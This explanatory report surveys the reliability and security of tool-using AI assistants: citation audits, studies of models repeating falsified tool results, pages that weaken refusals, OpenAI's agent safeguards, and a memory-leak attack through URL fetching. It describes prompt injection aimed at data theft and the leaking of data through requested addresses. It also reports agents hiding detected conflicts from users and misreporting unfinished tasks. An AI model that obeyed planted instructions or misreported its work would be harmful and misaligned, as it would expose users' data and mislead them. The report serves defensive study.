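| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
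| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
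| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most models, nearly every link worked and the large majority led to a relevant page, but only about half of the citations supported the claim. Someone who only checks whether the links open or the pages are on topic would miss most of these failures.

Newer models did not always do better in this audit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both answer more than 80% of BrowseComp questions correctly in their developers' tests, but only about half of their citations passed this audit.

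The team also varied the maximum number of tool calls two of the models could make. With a maximum of two, about 80% of each model's citations supported their claims. With a maximum of 150, the figure fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, though almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read many sources mixes up which one contained which fact.

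That explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one. A model that has made 150 searches may write a longer report with many more specific figures than one that has made two, and those figures are harder to support than simple claims. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Its score then stayed between 35% and 46% up to 100 calls before falling to 17%, and a drop that sudden could be a quirk of the sample. Opus 4.6's more gradual decline is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

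Two features of the method make the error rates look high. The judge counted a citation as a failure if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain, so many of the unsupported claims may still be true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model had not meant it to support. The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 130, but several reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. Each model may have answered only part of the set.

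Other audits are more favourable to the products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two, including DeepResearch Bench, which tested products on 100 doctoral-level tasks and checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The share of cited pages that did ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. These results date from 2025, before the current models.

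The second audit, DRACO (2026), uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity. The best system earned 65% of the available marks for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, its two weakest areas. These are marks on a grading scheme, not shares of correct citations, so they can't be compared directly with the other figures.

Across these audits, the share of unsupported citations ranges from about one in twenty to more than half. Much of this spread probably arises because some audits test finished products and others test bare models in a test agent, and because some judges read the pages more strictly than others. None of these audits covers the late 2026 versions of the deep research products.

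### The time saved and the cost of checking

OpenAI promotes deep research mainly as a way to save time, saying it produces in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025) recommends it for consulting, finance and law, where teams must draw on many documents. OpenAI also says the citations make reports easy to verify, and it tells users of ordinary search to review the linked sources before making decisions.

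How easy the answer is to check depends on the question. For the television series, the assistant might open 150 pages, but the user can confirm the answer with four. Deep research works best on questions like this, because the user gets nearly all the benefit of the search and can still be sure of the result.

A long report is different because every claim needs its own check. If a report has 50 cited claims and each takes two minutes to check, a full check takes an hour and forty minutes, several times as long as the run itself. It takes that long even if only three claims are unsupported, because the reader doesn't know in advance which three.

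Checking a random sample works best when many claims are unsupported. If half of the 50 claims are unsupported, ten checks will almost certainly find some of them. If only three are unsupported, as at the 94% rate DeepResearch Bench found for Claude, ten checks will miss all three about half the time. Three weak claims may not matter to someone who wants an overview of an unfamiliar subject, but a lawyer's case could depend on one of them. DRACO's grading schemes have their heaviest penalties in medicine and law, and law is one of the fields OpenAI recommends the product for.

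Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages can create a false sense of trust. They recommend that developers monitor citation quality and have agents read fewer sources more carefully. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) goes further and argues that every key claim should link to the specific evidence for it, with a note of how the evidence supports the claim and of any sources that disagree. A record of what the agent did is not enough by this standard, so the activity history in a ChatGPT report helps only a little. It shows how the research progressed but not which passage supports which sentence. The citations in Claude's web search come closer because they quote the source.

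Developers have also begun to automate the checking. On December 1, 2026, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues introduced a Citation Checker for Google's agent platform, Antigravity, to help scientists verify references (*Google Antigravity*, 2026). Such a tool could considerably reduce the hour and forty minutes. But if it relies on a model to judge whether a page supports a claim, it will make mistakes, and users will need to know how often it approves bad citations before they can skip their own check.

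## Two experiments on assistants misled by what their tools return

In the citation audits, models often misreported what a page contained. An assistant can also mislead the user by accurately reporting a page that is wrong, and a genuine page can make a model more willing to help with a request it would otherwise refuse. Two papers from 2026 measured these last two effects. Neither used prompt injection, since the tool results contained false facts or ordinary web text but no instructions to the model.

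### False results from search, summaries and code

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, most of them small or mid-sized, from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. They let each model use a tool, altered the tool's result, and checked whether the false content reached the final answer.

The web search experiment used 418 factual questions, such as who is chancellor of Germany. The model chose its own queries and searched the live web, but a second model rewrote the results to include a false answer before the first model saw them. In the main condition the false answer was plausible, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. In two other conditions it was an unrelated value, such as "11", or an invented name.

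The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that returns a summary of a document. The researchers replaced one main claim in each of its summaries of 45 papers and novels. The third was code execution, tested on 300 arithmetic problems. The model's program ran normally, but the software then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to two. In half the problems it also reversed the sign.

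A model that repeats a false search result may not have known the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also asked every question three times without the tool. The last column of the table covers only questions the model answered correctly at least two of those three times.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Repeated the false result | Repeated it where the model had been correct |
|---|---|---|---|
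| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models varied widely around these averages. In the search test, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave up 21% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4 nano gave up 76%. In the arithmetic test, GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the problems on its own, yet repeated the tool's false output on 60% of the problems it could solve. Meta's Muse Glimmer repeated the false output on only 5% of the problems it could solve, but gave up 59% of its correct answers in the search test.

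Models did reject many of the more obvious errors. They gave up only 7% of their correct answers when the search results named an unrelated value. In arithmetic, they gave up 51% when the false number had the right sign and 16% when it had the wrong sign.

Some of this deference is sensible, because a new chancellor, for example, may have taken office since a model was trained. But the models gave up correct answers almost as often on facts that never change (54%) as on facts that change quickly (56%). Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

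A more serious objection is that the rewriting removed the correct answer from every search result the model received, so searching again could not recover it. On the real web, a false claim about Laika would usually appear beside many correct ones. The search figures therefore measure what models do when all their evidence is wrong, not how often search misleads people. The closest everyday case is a fact with a single source, such as a price listed only on a phone company's own website.

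The arithmetic test has a different weakness. The standing instructions told the model to solve the problem with the tool, which some models may have taken to mean that the tool's output was the required answer. When the same false number appeared in the user's message instead, six of the models repeated it 2% of the time, compared with 40% when it came from the tool. For search, the two rates were nearly the same.

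### Models that noticed the error and repeated it

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models write out their full reasoning before answering. In the arithmetic runs where they gave the false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct number 73% and 64% of the time. The final answers rarely mentioned either. Across all models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or arithmetic result warned the user, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer.

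The models often noticed the conflict, so an instruction about what to do next might help. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six of the models. The table shows how often the models still repeated a plausible false result.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
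| If there is a conflict, check it another way | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about any conflict | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The first instruction helped most with search and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy when the tools were right, from 94.2% to 90.9% in search. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 91% to 72%, probably because it searched less often. The instruction to check conflicts lowered accuracy hardly at all, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Their search test may understate how much this instruction helps, because the follow-up searches also returned altered results. In arithmetic, where a model can redo the sum itself, the same instruction halved the rate for GPT-5.4 nano but made no difference for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

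Reliability labels helped less. When the models were told to take the labels into account, they still repeated the false answer 70.3% of the time with every search result labeled low in reliability, compared with 74.9% when results were labeled high. Without that instruction, the labels had no reliable effect. Labeling also requires someone to know in advance which results are poor.

Further training worked no better. The only method that lowered the rate in all three models tested did so by less than five percentage points. This is surprising, because simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could tell correct arithmetic results from false ones almost perfectly. That activity evidently encoded a difference that the models' answers did not reflect. Directly adjusting the activity reduced the errors somewhat, but at the strongest setting it also made answers based on correct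 results worse.

### Larger models and more ordinary faults

Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These repeated the false answer about half the time and gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers, compared with an average of 56% for the original 14 models. But the test had only 90 questions, and the error range for Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than any model in the study.

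The researchers also tested models with short instructions rather than finished products such as ChatGPT, which may add their own checks. Citations, the most visible of these checks, would help little here because the cited page would support the false claim.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) suggests that less thorough tampering can also mislead agents. It tested four agents with the kinds of faults real software produces, such as locked databases, missing permissions and incomplete data. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When a tool denied access outright, the agents mostly reported that they could not finish. Incomplete data led to wrong answers most often, in 38% of runs with that fault. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

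Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, in which a stronger model reviewed the agent's steps and a program checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in the tool results. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. The program catches figures the agent invented, but it would not catch the errors in the Yang experiment, where the false figure came from the tool.

Newer models can also miss plainly impossible results. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a tool returned spatially inconsistent data to eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none challenged it.

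### When a relevant page weakens a refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether reading a web page on the subject of a request makes a model less likely to refuse it. They paired 320 harmful requests from a standard safety test with 1,405 genuine, unaltered web pages. For each request, they looked for pages ranging from ones that opposed the activity, such as safety warnings, to ones that directly enabled it.

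The main experiment used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Human graders agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's grades on a sample of replies.

| Condition | What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Page in the prompt | The page's text and the request together | 2.47 |
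| Page fetched by a tool | An address and the request together; the model fetched the page, then replied | 2.66 |
| Page fetched beforehand | An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in a second message | 2.44 |

The researchers counted replies scoring 3 or more as successful attacks. The share of these replies rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

The model read the same stored text in the second and third rows, so comparing them separates the effect of the page from the effect of fetching it. Putting the text in the prompt accounted for 0.67 of the total 0.86-point rise, or more than three quarters, and fetching it with a tool added the other 0.19. The effect of the page was statistically reliable in all eight models, and the extra effect of the tool was reliable in five.

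Even that extra effect may not come entirely from fetching, because the models with a tool also had standing instructions about how to use it. Nawal and colleagues did rule out the labels around a tool result as the explanation. When they put those labels around text in the prompt, without a tool call, scores still stayed below those for real fetching in eight of nine models.

Pages about the activity raised the average score even when they opposed it. The average was 2.91 with pages that enabled the activity and 2.25 with pages that opposed it, which was still a quarter higher than with no page. Nawal and colleagues call the increase from opposing pages the Safe Source Paradox, and it was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Irrelevant pages did not raise the score. When the model fetched one, the average was 1.72, slightly below the score for the request alone.

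The proposed explanation is that a page on the subject, whatever its stance, triggers knowledge the model already has. Two checks on a pair of Qwen models support this. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful replies did not occur in the opposing page, so the models were not copying it. When the researchers replaced the page's key terms with neutral ones but kept its warnings, most of the tendency to refuse returned. They estimated that tendency from the first word of the reply, counting words such as "I" and "As" as signs of refusal. This measure is crude because a helpful reply can also start with those words.

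### Separating the page from the request

The proposed remedy, DEFER, is in the fourth row of the table. The model first fetches the page in response to a harmless instruction, then receives the actual request. Nawal and colleagues argue that a model which has already fetched a page for a harmful request has in effect started the task, and is then less likely to refuse. Separating the two steps lowered the average score from 2.66 to 2.44, about a quarter of the rise. The models also remained useful, with average accuracy across seven models on 94 ordinary trivia questions rising from 69% to 85%.

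DEFER suits a product where the user pastes a link or selects a document. It is much harder to apply when the assistant does its own searching, because the assistant needs the request to decide what to look for.

The main experiment did not include screening, the more obvious safeguard, but Nawal and colleagues tested it separately with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The filter flagged only 39% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful activity. Screening the replies cut successful attacks to 5.1% with fetching and 3.6% without a page, but the false-positive rate with fetching was 21% to 25%. The filter did best on the requests alone, flagging 97% of them.

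A product with a comparable filter on incoming requests would therefore stop nearly all of these requests before fetching anything. But the test requests were openly harmful, and a disguised one would be harder to catch. When the researchers replaced them with a neutral request to summarize the same pages, the filter flagged 35% of the pairs. They did not test whether such requests lead to harmful replies.

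The effect was also smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Opposing pages raised scores by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These figures leave out copyright requests, for which the pages mostly lowered scores. Fetching the page beforehand helped five of six commercial models slightly or moderately and made DeepSeek-V3 worse. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

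An earlier paper, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), found the same general pattern. Four small open models and GPT-4o mini refused less often when they had access to Wikipedia or the web. Safety reminders in the prompt reversed much of the drop for some combinations of model and tool, but little or none of it for others.

More recently, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that eight open-weight models refused less often when tools were available, even before they had fetched a page. In the Nawal experiment, by contrast, fetching an irrelevant page left refusals about as strong as before. The results may differ because Rodríguez and colleagues requested harmful actions that the model could carry out with the available tools, while Nawal and colleagues requested harmful text.

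### What changes when a request needs many retrievals

The more retrievals an answer draws on, the more likely it is to repeat a false result. Suppose that one retrieval in 50 returns a plausible falsehood and the model repeats half of them, roughly the rate for the four larger models in the Yang study. Each retrieval then has a 1% chance of adding an error. If the errors are independent and the answer uses a fact from every retrieval, the chance of at least one error is about 5% over the five pages of the phone comparison and about 40% over 50 retrievals.

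Errors can also build on each other. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models answered more than 98% of the tasks correctly when the tools for both steps returned correct results, but between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones, depending on whether the fact came from search or a sub-agent.

But later retrievals can correct earlier ones. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions that require combining facts from several pages. It scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct pages, 22.3 with no evidence and only 4.7 when every search returned the wrong pages. When the first result was misleading but later searches could return correct pages, its score recovered to 39.1.

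So the risk depends on whether later steps test the earlier ones. They often do in a BrowseComp question, because a wrong candidate will usually fail to match one of the remaining clues. But in the phone comparison, the model reads each seller's price only once, and nothing on the other four sites will reveal that the first price was wrong. An easy precaution would be to find a second source for the one or two figures that decide the comparison.

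The effect on refusals probably does not grow in the same way. Nawal and colleagues tested one page per request, and Yu and colleagues found that the drop in refusals was largely independent of how deeply the agent searched. Still, an assistant on a long search chooses pages for their relevance and fetches them after receiving the request, and that combination produced the highest scores. A filter on the user's request runs before any page arrives, so it works equally well however many pages the assistant fetches.

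## ChatGPT agent and its successors: acting on websites for the user

Since January 2025 OpenAI has released four products that can act on websites for the user: Operator, ChatGPT agent, ChatGPT Work and dots. When an assistant only reports the wrong price for a phone contract, the user can still check it before buying, but if the assistant also fills in the order form, the mistake can cost the user money.

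### From Operator to dots

Operator was a research preview of an agent that clicked and typed in a browser running on OpenAI's computers. Deep research followed a month later and could read far more pages, but could not act on them. In July 2025 OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the product's risks and tests, also lists a terminal for running code and connections to outside accounts such as Google Drive.

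ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, extended this from single tasks to recurring ones. A user can schedule a task or have it start when something happens, such as an email arriving. On a desktop computer, Work can click and type in the user's own programs as well as in a built-in browser. At the same launch, OpenAI said it would discontinue Atlas, its separate web browser. The company was aiming for August 9, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

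OpenAI released dots on September 29, 2026. *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "always-on agents", each with its own cloud computer. At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the extension to Plus on December 2 lowered the minimum subscription price for access to $20 a month. Over the same two months, OpenAI switched dots from off to on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise.

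The current products are Work and dots. ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator, and Work has probably replaced ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September to November list many new features for Work and dots but none for ChatGPT agent.

Each product has required the user to be present less than the one before. ChatGPT agent worked on a task the user had just requested. Work can start at eight in the morning while the user is on a train, and a dot can find tasks without being asked. Safeguards that rely on the user watching the screen therefore cover less than they did in 2025.

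### How ChatGPT agent acted on a website

ChatGPT agent gave the model a remote computer with several tools, the most important of which was a visual browser. The model used this browser in the usual agentic loop, with clicks and keystrokes as its tool calls and a new screenshot of the page as each result. Because it was a full browser, it could also display prices that a page fills in with JavaScript, which Claude's web fetch tool may miss. The model also had a text-based browser for pages it only had to read.

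The terminal ran programs and produced spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI restricted its network access to GET requests, which retrieve data from an address, and allowed these only for images, certain datasets such as official government statistics, and related information. A program in the terminal therefore could not submit an order form and could send private data to few places.

Connectors, the third part, let the agent read from the user's accounts in other services. They made the agent more useful but gave attackers more data to steal. At launch, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not use hidden instructions in a web page to extract stored information about the user.

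### Ordering a phone contract

In the phone comparison, the 30-dollar contract was the cheapest over two years. Suppose the user had asked ChatGPT agent to order it.

1. The agent opens the seller's site, selects the contract and puts it in the basket. It does not need to stop, because the user can still empty the basket.
2. The site asks for a login. The user takes control of the remote browser and types the password. OpenAI does not collect or store what the user enters in this "takeover mode", according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*.
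3. If the site counts as sensitive, "watch mode" starts and stays on for the rest of the task. The agent pauses whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI's examples of sensitive sites are email and banking, so a phone account might not qualify.
4. The agent fills in the user's name and address. A mistake here can reveal private information before the user has bought anything.
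5. Before placing the order, the agent stops and asks for confirmation. The user can look at the page, correct the order or approve it.
6. The agent submits the order and reads the seller's reply.

Software outside the model enforces watch mode, the stop in step 3, so the model cannot skip it once it has started. OpenAI trained the model to ask for the confirmation in step 5, but this works only if the model recognizes that the next click matters. For example, it could click a button labelled "Continue" without asking, even though the button places the order immediately.

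OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some tasks completely, including bank transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods.

This supervision takes up some of the time the agent is supposed to save. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* (2025) puts the agent's output at "as many as 1 complicated cupcake order per hour".

### What OpenAI's tests found

In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of all actions that required it, about the same rate as the GPT-4o and o3 versions of Operator. OpenAI considers this figure too low because the test counted many correct runs as failures. The rates were higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

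ChatGPT agent refused 89% of requests for high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator with o3.

In a manual test of eight tasks with a high risk of revealing sensitive data, the agent made no mistakes. But with so few tasks, an agent that leaked data in one out of five such tasks would still pass all eight about 17% of the time.

The tests of prompt injection gave weaker results. The table shows how often each agent resisted the attack.

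| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The last row covers attacks in which a hidden instruction might tell the agent to open the user's mailbox, find a document and send it to the attacker. A third of these attacks succeeded against ChatGPT agent. It did worse than Operator with o3 in both tests of data theft in the visual browser, even though it was newer and had access to more of the user's data.

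These figures describe the model alone. The finished product also had automated monitors and filters, confirmations and watch mode, so an attack that fooled the model could still fail. There is no matching result for the whole product, so the table mainly shows how much the other safeguards still had to stop. OpenAI tested confirmations separately from injections, so the 100% rate for ordinary purchases does not measure how often an agent would still ask for confirmation after a malicious page had taken it over.

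OpenAI wrote and ran these tests itself, and its tables do not show how many attacks the percentages are based on. The best score, 99.5%, was on synthetic (software-generated) attacks. The score was 95% on scenarios from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. The red-teaming test also used a different browser, so the drop may have more than one cause.

Several outside cybersecurity organizations did their own red teaming, focusing on ways to steal data. OpenAI used their findings to improve its defences but published neither the attacks nor their success rates, saying that details would help future attackers. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the attacks, but a weaker one for withholding the rates, which would not have taught anyone how to attack the product. Public contests, covered in a later section, provide more comparable figures.

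### Safeguards for Work and dots

OpenAI says Work combines user settings with automated checks. Users decide what Work can access, when it should check in and which actions need approval. A feature called Auto-review uses OpenAI's most advanced models to examine important actions in connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorized sharing of sensitive information. Administrators of company accounts can also limit network access and block sensitive actions. The launch announcement includes no test results for these safeguards.

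Unlike watch mode, auto-review can operate while the user is asleep. But the reviewer is also a language model, so if it reads the same malicious page as the agent, the same instructions may mislead it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what input the reviewer receives.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, "Custom Rules" for users' preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch, also came with a monitor that checks for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. If the monitor finds one, it can pause or stop the conversation until the user has reviewed it.

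The clearest improvement is in payments. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot make purchases. The user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet gives the shop a substitute payment credential, so neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number. ChatGPT agent relied on the model to ask for approval, whereas Wallet prevents the dot from using the saved card until the user approves the payment, even if the dot misunderstands the page or follows a hidden instruction. Wallet is available only in the United States, and its protection covers only payments.

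OpenAI has loosened other limits. ChatGPT agent launched without memory, whereas a dot can use what ChatGPT remembers about the user's work. Connected apps now default to "Allow low-risk actions", so ChatGPT asks only before sensitive steps such as emailing someone. When OpenAI extended this default to new health data connections in September 2026, it noted that more than 70% of the people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. People may read the questions more carefully when there are fewer of them, a trade-off that users of coding agents also face with permission prompts.

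Keverenge reports that dots will also get their own email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into an email thread about finding a meeting time. Only the user can text a dot, but an email thread includes other people, and anything they write could reach the model, including instructions meant for it.

### How errors add up over thirty steps

Even without an attacker, errors accumulate over the steps of a task, just as false results accumulate over many retrievals. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

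| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would still make an error in more than a quarter of 31-step runs. Runs of that length are realistic. In *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), five agents given 300 tasks on websites averaged between 28 and 37 tool calls per task.

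Real runs do not follow the formula exactly, for two reasons. First, errors tend to occur in the same run. An agent that misunderstands the request will take many wrong steps in one run and perhaps none in the next. Suppose that a fifth of the steps are wrong in 5% of runs, and the rest of the runs have no errors. The average step is still 99% reliable, but about 95% of runs contain no error, rather than the 73% the formula gives.

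Second, agents can recover from some errors, such as by going back after clicking the wrong link. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing a 31-step task correctly from 73% to 97%. But recovery takes extra steps, and some actions can't be undone. In one WebArena-Pro task, an agent sent an email meant for a customer to the wrong address. In another, an agent sent the wrong subscription price to the wrong person and then reported that it had finished.

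### Success rates in WebArena-Pro

The benchmark has 20 web applications modelled on services such as Gmail, Slack, Airbnb and Google Flights. They run on the researchers' computers, which reset each application before every task so that an agent's mistakes do not affect the next task. Typical tasks include finding the fastest flight on a certain date and writing a page in one application about a support ticket in another. An agent can take up to 50 browser actions per task, and it succeeds only if it meets all of the researchers' criteria.

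| Agent and model | All tasks | One site | Several sites | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 33.3 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% | 31.1 |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% | 29.8 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 59.8% | 46.9% | 28.1 |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% | 36.5 |

With 300 tasks, the margin of error is five or six percentage points, so the top three agents are effectively tied. If errors were independent and any error made the task fail, a 62.3% success rate over 31 steps would mean about 98.5% reliability per step. This is only a rough estimate, because many of the steps were calls for viewing a page, which could not damage anything.

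All five agents did worse when a task involved more than one site. The drop ranged from 10.5 percentage points for Claude Code to 17.2 for OpenCode with Kimi. Many errands that people would like to hand over, such as checking a calendar before booking a flight, involve more than one site.

Of the 633 failed runs, 59% met at least some of the criteria, and only 15% ran out of steps. OpenCode with Kimi collected all the details for a sales order and filled in the form, but reached the step limit before saving it. Claude Code stopped because it decided that a page it had to publish did not exist, although the other agents found the page and published it. A user who read only Claude Code's closing message would have wrongly believed that the page was missing from their account.

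Scores also depend on the program around the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 29.3% of the tasks in a simpler research agent and on 48.0% in OpenCode, an open coding agent. The scores above therefore don't show how well Work or a dot would do, because both have their own software and their newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, were not tested.

Several features of the benchmark make it harder than everyday use. The researchers removed any task that a test agent solved on the first attempt, and about a quarter of the tasks depend on audio or video. Some agents stopped to ask for clarification, which counted as a failure if they did not finish, though asking would often have been the right choice in a product with a user present. However, the applications contained no hostile instructions and no real money, so the benchmark does not measure the risks that confirmations are supposed to control.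 Kerboua and colleagues suggest testing for prompt injection in future work.

A final confirmation would catch only some of the agent's errors. The user would notice a hotel in the wrong city on the approval screen. They would be less likely to notice that the agent had overlooked a cheaper hotel, because the screen shows only the one it chose.

### Acting in the user's own browser

ChatGPT agent's browser ran on OpenAI's computers and could access only the accounts the user had logged into there. Work can also use the browser on the user's own machine, through a Chrome extension that OpenAI has since made available for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. This saves the user from logging in again, but the browser may already be signed in to the user's email, bank and employer's systems.

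Browsers have long protected these accounts from each other with the same-origin policy, which generally prevents a script from one origin from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port number, so https://shop.example and https://mail.example are different origins. If a user has both sites open in two tabs, the shop's code cannot read the mail, even though the browser is logged in to both.

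This barrier doesn't stop an agent from moving information between sites, because the agent reads pages the way a person does and can copy text from one tab into another. Many useful tasks require this, such as taking a booking number from an email and entering it on an airline's site. But if the shop's page contains a hidden instruction to copy the latest email into a review form, the agent may carry it out. The browser has nothing to block, because no script has crossed the barrier and the agent's clicks and keystrokes look like the user's own.

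A remote browser reduces the danger only while it has access to few of the user's accounts. In ChatGPT agent, users could stay logged in to a website after a task ended, until the site's cookies expired. Enterprise AI World reports that they could end all these sessions and delete the browsing data with one click in the settings, but they had to remember to do so. With permission, dots can also fill in logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. A dot with access to a user's mail, bank and shopping accounts carries much the same risk as an agent in the user's own browser, even though it runs on a remote computer.

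The number of accounts logged in during a task therefore matters more than where the browser runs. When ChatGPT agent launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised users to give it only "the minimum access required", and PC Gamer quotes his warning that attackers might trick agents "in ways we can't predict". One way to follow that advice in the user's own browser is to create a separate profile for the agent and log in only to the site the task needs. A hidden instruction on the phone seller's page could still spoil the order, but it couldn't get the agent into the user's email, because that account wouldn't be logged in.

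## How a web page drew personal details out through Claude's fetch tool

An assistant can leak private data without logging in to an account or filling in a form. In July 2026 the developer Ayush Paul published an attack that needed only Claude's memory and its tool for reading web pages. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes how a website he had built obtained his name, employer and home town during a conversation that looked harmless.

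The details came from Claude's memory. Each day the Claude app condenses a user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs, which it adds to every new conversation. The model can also search all past conversations. If someone asks Claude for help with a problem at work on Monday, their employer's name may be in the context window when they ask about a coffee shop on Friday.

### How reading a page sends data

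Web fetch only makes GET requests, so it can retrieve a page but can't post a message or upload a file. But the site's server must receive the requested address to return the right page, and websites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. If a model requests shop.example/anna-smith, the site's owner learns the name even if no such page exists.

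Loading an image also sends an address to a server. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported a leak of this kind in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added its first defence in December.

The assistant's reply may give no sign of the leak. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) hid instructions in the titles and descriptions that software collects to preview a link. The attack made an agent send out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, even when its final answer looked harmless. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model far weaker than Claude, so the success rate is a poor guide to current assistants.

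### Spelling a name by following links

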